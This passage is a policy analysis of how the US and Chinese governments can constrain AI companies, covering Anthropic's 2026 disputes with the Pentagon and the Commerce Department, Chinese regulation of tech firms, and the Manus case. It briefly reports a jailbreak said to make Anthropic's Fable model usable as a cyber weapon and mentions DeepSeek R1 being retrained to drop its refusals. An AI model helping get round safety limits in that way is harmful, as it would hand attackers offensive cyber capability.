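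The evidence is weakest for controls on staff. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese companies make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and some American engineers stopped work at Chinese plants. Chinese chipmaking depends on a small number of foreign specialists, but Chinese AI developers can train models with Chinese engineers. A similar rule for AI staff might therefore be more effective if Beijing imposed it than if Washington did, since most of the people it would need to stop are Chinese citizens, many of them working from offices in China.

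## The US government's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government had two disputes with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and punished the company when it refused. In June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use two new models without a licence, and the company shut both models down worldwide within hours. The June order lasted 18 days, and the February dispute is still in the courts. The two disputes are probably the best evidence so far of what the US government can make a frontier AI lab do.

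### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

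In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. The government said it distrusted the company. According to the legal publication Lawfare's summary of the government's case, officials feared that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting Anthropic's private view of morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians.

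On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. As Judge Lin later observed, these threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

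Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company relied on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips, so this ban would have put it out of business, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

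The Pentagon made its formal decision on 3 March under two procurement laws that Congress had written with foreign threats in mind. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, notes that the only earlier public use of the 2018 law was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached almost the opposite result from Judge Lin, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

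| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
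| Right to a hearing | The government had to hear Anthropic first | The need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Judge Lin thought the Pentagon's evidence was slim. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and in court the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. The day after the formal decision, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

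The majority of the court in Washington accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

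The government appealed Judge Lin's earlier injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, arguing that that court's ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

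Winning in court would not restore Anthropic's military business. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. By June, the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

In this dispute the state wanted less restraint than the company did, and the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, an advantage that a government promising restraint would lack. OpenAI announced a deal shortly after Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said its contract contained the limits Anthropic had asked for and more. But Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce them only by ending the contract, and Anthropic had just learned how damaging walking away could be. On 5 June a national security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company's voluntary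 commitment is weak if the government is a large customer and dislikes it. A foreign negotiator might wonder whether the Pentagon would accept a limit on AI that it had fought hard to remove from a contract.

The threat of punishment also failed to make Anthropic comply. The company told the court that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But it could hope that a judge would block them, and Judge Lin temporarily did so 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. The ban on dealing with military contractors would have hurt most, because it could have cut Anthropic off from the companies that supply its compute. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Belfield's proposal to deny chips to labs that break the rules would therefore probably need a new law before Washington could use it on American companies.

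Courts may be more likely to side with the government when it claims an emergency. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judges might defer in the same way to an order that stopped a dangerous model.

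### The June export-control order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. Officials became worried about such models, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the White House had planned a 90-day review but shortened it after AI companies objected. By its own terms, the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

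Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, the same kind of private order that had stopped Nvidia's chip sales, required a licence before foreign nationals could use either model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had not required users to state their nationality, and they could easily disguise their location, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

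On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he lifted the whole order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

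*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the security problem. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety limits). The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said that the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

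It is hard to tell from public evidence who was right. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings said the testers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, shutting down Anthropic's models gave little protection. But the comparison is less reassuring if the jailbreak also unlocked more powerful hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns before the models came back.

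Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to approve is-informed letters. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and insisted that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments.

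Skipping the review sped up the order, but it also meant the order did not commit the rest of the government. A foreign government would want that commitment before relying on an American promise.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The order was lawful only if the models were a kind of technology that the export rules cover, letting a foreigner use them counted as exporting that technology, and BIS had the power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Lawyers have doubted all three points.

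The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's weights, or trained parameters, fit this definition best. But Rozenshtein argues that a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, because the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses Claude. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter named no controlled item for which the models were necessary. The firm thinks BIS had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

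The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon, are controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter was about the models, not particular answers. A ban on all foreign use would also cover many harmless answers. To defend such a ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

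The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. Under this rule, an engineer who shows secret chip designs to a Canadian colleague in California has exported them to Canada. It is hard to say whether the technology behind Claude is released to a person who types in a question and reads the answer.

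BIS's past positions suggest that using Claude remotely is not an export. In 2016 it explained that the ability to access technology is not a release if the technology stays hidden, and a Claude user never sees the weights or the code. Its earlier advice on cloud computing had not treated remote use as an export either. The House also probably would not have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if the export rules already covered such use.

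The government's best reply is probably that access to a model does transfer some of the technology if a foreign lab can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this to Claude. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. This comparison helps Anthropic, but a court might not find it decisive, because distillation may be much easier than recovering source code.

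The order's breadth was another weakness. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this unprecedented, because earlier letters had mostly dealt with sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The section on emerging technologies has no such list, but it requires the president to run an interagency process to identify the technologies it covers, so the lack of interagency review may be a legal problem as well as a political one.

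On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what Congress had allowed. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on that argument. Even a strong case might have been hard to win quickly, because the 2018 statute exempts export controls from the usual law on challenging agencies. A company has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

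Anthropic complied immediately and negotiated, as Nvidia had done in 2025. Getting a court ruling takes much longer than issuing an order by letter, and a company that depends on BIS for later decisions has a reason not to sue. So the order worked in the short run, whether or not it was lawful. A government that promised restraint for several years could not rely on such compliance, because a company losing enough money would eventually sue.

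### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials were deciding when companies could release their best models and who could use them first, as a licensing system does. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the R Street Institute, from the other side of politics, also thought the order against Anthropic was the compulsory approval that Trump's executive order had ruled out.

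Kessler nearly confirmed this view at the July hearing. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

In June 2026, two leading labs held back their newest models because officials wanted them to, and OpenAI did so without an order. The United States has so few frontier labs that the government could probably delay every major American release for a few weeks with letters and phone calls.

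A delay of a few weeks is much less than an international promise would require. The Commerce Department sent its letter to one company and published no criteria. It did not restrict GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic said the model could find the same flaws. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right about Anthropic, which encouraged the suspicion that officials were retaliating against the company. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but kept it secret. Other governments cannot check whether the United States is meeting a standard they have never seen, and American labs cannot plan around it.

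OpenAI also had little reason to fight, because it expected general release within weeks and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It would have much more to lose from a limit lasting years, and the June order's doubtful legal basis would then matter more. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile. The European Union, for example, had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it.

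Neither lab had to stop building models. As Chatham House notes, restricting a model just before its release does not slow development. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 throughout, including to help train later models. Americans outside the company lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. If it had checked their passports, it could have obeyed the same letter and kept selling both models to Americans. The method therefore suits a promise to keep a model from foreigners much better than a promise not to build or use it.

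### Other powers to stop a release or a training run

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from the Korean War. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence orders first. The government normally uses these powers to increase supply. A president might try to use them to keep chips away from a training run, but this would be a novel use of the Act, and he would have to argue that it promoted national defence. Another part of the Act may be more useful, because it allows companies to make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. This would remove one obstacle to a joint pause by the labs, although a lab could still refuse to join.

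Emergency powers might avoid the argument over what counts as an export, but they have other gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has already used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But an exception called the Berman Amendment bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify. The Act also seems a poor fit for a training run that an American company carries out at home with its own money and staff.

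Without a statute, a president probably could not order such a run to stop. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Anthropic relied on the same principle to challenge Trump's instruction to federal agencies. Judge Lin rejected only this claim outright, finding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the authority to tell agencies which products to stop using. An order to a private lab about its own research would be closer to the steel case.

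The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits even Congress. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption, that the amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights. If it does, a ban on publishing an open-weight model would be harder to defend than a ban on training one, because training is less like speech. This is a problem for the government because its existing export powers apply to sharing a model with foreigners and hardly apply to training.

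An order against a single company also raises problems that a general law would mostly avoid. A company singled out by the government can claim that officials are punishing it for its opinions, and the Fifth Amendment often entitles it to a hearing before the government acts. The government does not normally owe each company a hearing when it makes a rule for a whole industry. In this respect, the Constitution limits industry-wide restraints less than it limits orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

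Congress has not passed such a law. The pending Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about whether remote use is an export, but it would not limit what Americans do at home. In the summer, members introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to address the issues the June order raised. The think tank wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that he discloses the decision and courts can review it. Federal policy on releasing models still depends largely on voluntary arrangements, including the accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September.

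At least one lab would accept a compulsory system. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Kessler was less keen on new rules, telling the House committee that more regulation did not mean more national security. Amodei's proposal is about deployment, so a law modelled on it might still allow a lab to train and privately use a model that it could not release.

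## How China disciplines its technology firms, from Ant Group to Manus

Chinese officials have several times made large technology companies give up something valuable. In 2020 they stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and in 2026 they made Meta undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus. No court had to approve either decision, and neither Ant nor Meta appears to have sued over it. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the Pentagon ten days after Hegseth announced the company's designation.

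These cases are good evidence that a party-state can make its firms obey, but they concerned what companies publish, who owns them and where they raise money. There is no public sign that Chinese regulators have ever made a company stop training a model, or withhold one from release, because it was too capable.

### The campaign of 2020 and 2021

Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay and by 2020 was one of China's largest arrangers of consumer loans. It planned to raise at least $34 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded both companies, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. Ma then disappeared from public view for three months (von Carnap, *Private Enterprise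 under Xiconomics*, 2025).

The regulators also had an ordinary reason to step in. Ant kept on its own books only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Regulators published draft rules on this kind of lending on the day they summoned Ma. They had presumably started writing the rules before his speech, though the speech probably affected the timing.

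In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.7 billion, under the Anti-Monopoly Law. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun 2026) treats the fine as a consequence of the Ant affair. The regulator formally found that Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its platform, and Alibaba promised to stop.

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had urged it to wait. Within days the CAC opened a review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Existing users could still book rides, but Didi could not register new ones for about 18 months. It left the New York exchange in June 2022. A month later the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under data and cybersecurity laws and, according to Nye and Sun,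 accused it of pretending to comply while working against the regulator.

Ant needed permission to list in Shanghai, so officials could block the listing in advance. Didi needed no such permission from China to list in New York, so it could ignore informal advice, and the CAC could only punish it afterwards. Beijing closed this gap in 2022 by requiring internet companies with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. A weakest-link limit on AI would also need prior permission, since a penalty like Didi's would come after the firm had built the model.

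The fines were small compared with the stock market losses. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, which took more than $600 billion off its value. Chinese technology companies together lost over $1 trillion, and venture capital investment in China fell as well. Pandemic lockdowns and an American threat to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges also contributed to these declines. But investors plainly feared further penalties, and their fear probably frightened executives more than the fines did. It also hurt the government, which relies on these companies for jobs and growth.

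The government gradually ended the campaign. In July 2023 regulators closed the Ant affair with a fine of about $1 billion. In February 2025 Xi Jinping received leading technology executives at a symposium, and two months later China adopted a law to promote private business, which many observers read as a retreat. By then Ma had reappeared in state media as a model of loyalty. Nye and Sun point out that Xi also used the symposium to tell private companies to align their thinking and actions with the party's, so he was not offering them independence.

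### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party also has a permanent presence inside private companies. The Company Law has provided for party cells since 1993, and von Carnap writes that an amendment in 2005 made them mandatory. By 2023 private companies had 1.6 million cells, according to official figures. Von Carnap puts the share of companies with cells above 90 percent on average across industries and close to 100 percent in technology. Those percentages must leave out most small firms, because China has more than 50 million private companies. Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 party members in 2018.

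The numbers are evidence that the party is present in firms, but not that it makes decisions there. Party cells teach ideology, monitor legal compliance and check employees' loyalty. Von Carnap says that some also steer executives, but public examples of a cell changing a product or an investment are hard to find. At ByteDance the party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also editor-in-chief, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). This suggests that the committee was closer to content decisions than to engineering.

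A golden share is a small state holding, often about 1 percent, that carries special rights. Xi encouraged the idea in 2013 so the state could keep some control of media companies while they took private money. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered online news providers to adopt golden shares. Sayari, which sells corporate data, traced the holders of these shares through company records.

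| Company | Unit in which the state holds a share | Holder | Date | What is known of the rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng | The CAC's investment fund | 2020 | One director, with a veto on some content and financing decisions |
| ByteDance | Beijing Douyin | A company partly owned by the CAC's fund | April 2021 | One director, with a say over strategy, mergers, profits and top posts |
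| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou | Beijing's state broadcaster | Late 2022 | One new director; Kuaishou denies that the holder has a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler | The CAC's investment fund | January 2023 | One new director; the CAC gained tighter control of content on a video site and a web browser |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | A company linked to the CAC | October 2023 | Unclear |

The best evidence that the state's directors have real power comes from ByteDance. The charter of its Beijing unit gives the state's director, the former CAC official Wu Shugang, a vote on the group's top three executives and on their pay. However, no public case shows Wu using these rights to block anything. Sayari has weaker evidence on some other directors, whom it links to the CAC partly because they share names with CAC officials.

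The golden shares are also mostly in the wrong companies for an AI agreement. The cases von Carnap counts as confirmed are mainly internet platforms and include no specialist AI developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the state took a share in every frontier lab, it might learn a good deal. A director who votes on investment plans would notice a plan to spend billions on chips, but might not understand what the company meant to train on them.

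Evidence of influence is strongest where officials confront a company directly. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a self-criticism pledging loyalty to socialist values, and the company promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Regulators also call companies in for formal interviews and tell them what to correct to avoid a penalty. Von Carnap counts 1,998 interviews in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, or four a day, and 11,159 in 2024, or about thirty a day. The rise suggests that officials find interviews useful, but also that companies keep doing things that officials have to correct.

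### Registering public AI services

China does require advance permission for one kind of AI activity. Rules that the CAC and six other agencies put into force in August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the CAC if it offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had approved it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

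A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment and lists 31 risks, including content that violates socialist values, discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should decline to answer. The developer can run these tests itself and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them on to Beijing.

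The system has clearly changed how models behave. Chinese chatbots, for example, either refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeat the official account. But the standard covers dangerous capabilities only in its introduction and sets no pass mark for them. Under the introduction's guidance, developers should be careful with AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and should watch for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons.

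Because the 2023 rules apply only to public services, a lab can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. Registration also does not control what happens to an open-weight model after its release. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer the political questions it had refused, and published the result.

Regulators could reuse the registration system for an AI agreement, because companies already know the procedure and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a service off the market. They would have to move the check from release to training and replace most of the test questions with tests of what a model can do.

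### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Its Chinese founders built it on Western language models. Crellin recounts in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) that the company closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-registered. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese rules on taking capital and intellectual property abroad. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more, and that no Chinese ownership would remain.

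In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened a review under its rules on export control and technology transfer, according to Techweez (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Chinese law lets government departments impose such exit bans on national security grounds without a trial. Fortune (2026) describes the bans as routine for people whom Beijing may investigate.

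On 27 April the NDRC issued a one-sentence announcement prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and ordering the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it obeyed the order. From the beginning of June it kept Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). At the time, the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

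On 11 August, 106 days after the order, Manus said it would become independent again and delete some of the user data from its time under Meta to satisfy regulators in certain countries (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). Tencent and two other early investors agreed to buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid, according to iFeng's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). In October Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026) at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). It is unclear whether the founders can now leave China.

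Manus had moved its headquarters, its registration and its ownership out of China, and Beijing still got it back. Beijing's reach was impressive, but it depended on the founders, who lived in Singapore, going to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. Other founders have now seen what can happen and may stay away. Meta also had reason to comply, since it earned more than $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, most of them selling to customers abroad.

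The parties also lost surprisingly little by complying with the order. Meta apparently recovered most of its money, and the founders run the company again. The buyers may have got a bargain, since Manus's annual recurring revenue had grown from $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million by June, partly thanks to Meta's advertising system, according to a report cited by iFeng. An order to stop developing the product would have destroyed all of this value, and the case does not show whether the same people would have obeyed such an order as readily.

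Beijing could return the shares to Chinese investors, but it could not take back what Meta's engineers had learned from Manus in the five months before the two companies were separated. A government that discovered a forbidden training run late would have the same difficulty, because it could seize the model but not remove what the staff knew about building it.

### Draft export controls and the missing AI law

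In October 2026 Beijing proposed written rules for some of what it had done to Manus case by case. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies already have to register some transfers in advance, even though the list is only a draft.

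China has used this list successfully before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to it. When ByteDance gave American investors a majority of TikTok's US business in January 2026, it kept control of the algorithm. Nye and Sun present this as ByteDance putting alignment with the party above commercial interests, but the company would also have needed a licence to hand the algorithm over.

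The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model in a data centre abroad, giving Beijing clearer legal authority over some of Chinese companies' work in South-East Asia. It would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the American order against Anthropic in June treated such remote use as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would probably do little to slow the release of open-weight models.

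The ministries cited "misuse and abuse" of the technology as one reason for the controls, according to Chan's report for Fortune, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). That reason relates the controls more closely to AI safety than the older instruments, but like the American controls, they would restrict foreigners rather than domestic development.

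China has no general AI law, though the State Council, its cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023. In July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed it up. On 3 November an NDRC official made much the same promise and added that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The industry ministry says that China has nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities are trying out ethics reviews (闫, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

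The lack of a law on AI training matters less in China than it would in the United States, because Beijing acted against Ant, Didi and Manus without waiting for legislation. But such a law could require companies to report training, and a foreign government could read the law and ask how officials were applying it.

### Whether these powers could limit AI

Beijing has sanctions that companies fear, and it can apply them within days. Only a few Chinese companies can train frontier models, and most of their senior staff live in China. If officials knew that one of these companies was about to release a forbidden model, they could very probably stop the release. China looks better placed to do this than the United States, where a similar order would rest on export rules that may not cover it.

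It is much less certain that officials would know about a forbidden training run. They built these instruments to control content, capital and loyalty, which all leave traces officials can recognise. A censor can read a post, and a share sale needs documents and a buyer. A training run is much harder to recognise, and someone has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. Party members inside a lab, many of whom are engineers, might report a forbidden run, but this has not been tried in public. China could build the missing expertise, and the NDRC's promise of life-cycle standards may be a start.

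A different objection is that companies already follow the party's wishes, and that the party wants faster growth. Nye and Sun call this "proactive alignment" and argue that since the campaign, companies work out what Beijing wants and do it before anyone gives an order. A week after the symposium in February 2025, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $55 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek gave its models away under a very permissive licence more than a year before the government's annual report promised to support open-source AI.

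Commercial motives explain much of this equally well. Planning $55 billion of spending takes longer than a week, and Alibaba's cloud revenue was soon growing by 34 percent a year. American cloud companies were spending even more without pressure from a ruling party. Nye and Sun also cite Zhipu, a developer that trained a model entirely on Huawei's chips, but it did so after the United States had restricted its access to American technology. It is therefore hard to say how much companies would give up to please Beijing if compliance reduced their profits, as a limit on AI would.

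Beijing's signals currently favour speed. At a briefing in July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He then listed plans for quicker innovation, wider use and more AI start-ups, and noted that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times (TMTPost, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). An executive who wanted to please the government would probably take this as a reason to build and publish more. If Beijing clearly wanted restraint, the same wish to please could make companies slow down before a formal order arrived. But if it asked for speed and safety together, they could choose whichever reading was more profitable.

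Beijing can also drop a limit as easily as it imposes one. Its campaign against the technology companies lasted less than three years, and the government relaxed it when the economy needed those companies, without any of them having to win a court case or persuade a legislature. A long limit on AI would put similar pressure on growth, and foreigners could not contest its removal in a Chinese court. They might not even learn of the change, as with Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips. The United States also reversed itself when it promised to grant licences for Nvidia's H20 about three months after it began requiring them, but that became public almost at once.

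Local governments complicate matters further because they fund some of the companies they supervise. Nye and Sun report that in March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics firms nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for training models, an average of about 5 million each. Shanghai later announced 10 billion yuan of vouchers for computing power, models and data, which can cover the full cost of renting computing power. Nye and Sun see these subsidies as a means of control, since a company that displeased the state could lose them. That may be true of small start-ups, but the threat would have little effect on Alibaba, whose spending plan was 38 times the size of Shanghai's whole programme.

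A city government that has paid for a start-up's computing power also wants the start-up to release a better model, and the provincial office of the CAC that first examines the model works alongside officials who are trying to attract AI companies. Beijing already has trouble keeping investment orderly. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that in July the NDRC expected 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks by 2030 and warned against a headlong rush to build them. If Beijing agreed to a limit on training, it would need some of these local officials to report companies they had helped to fund.

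## China's illegal CFC-11 production

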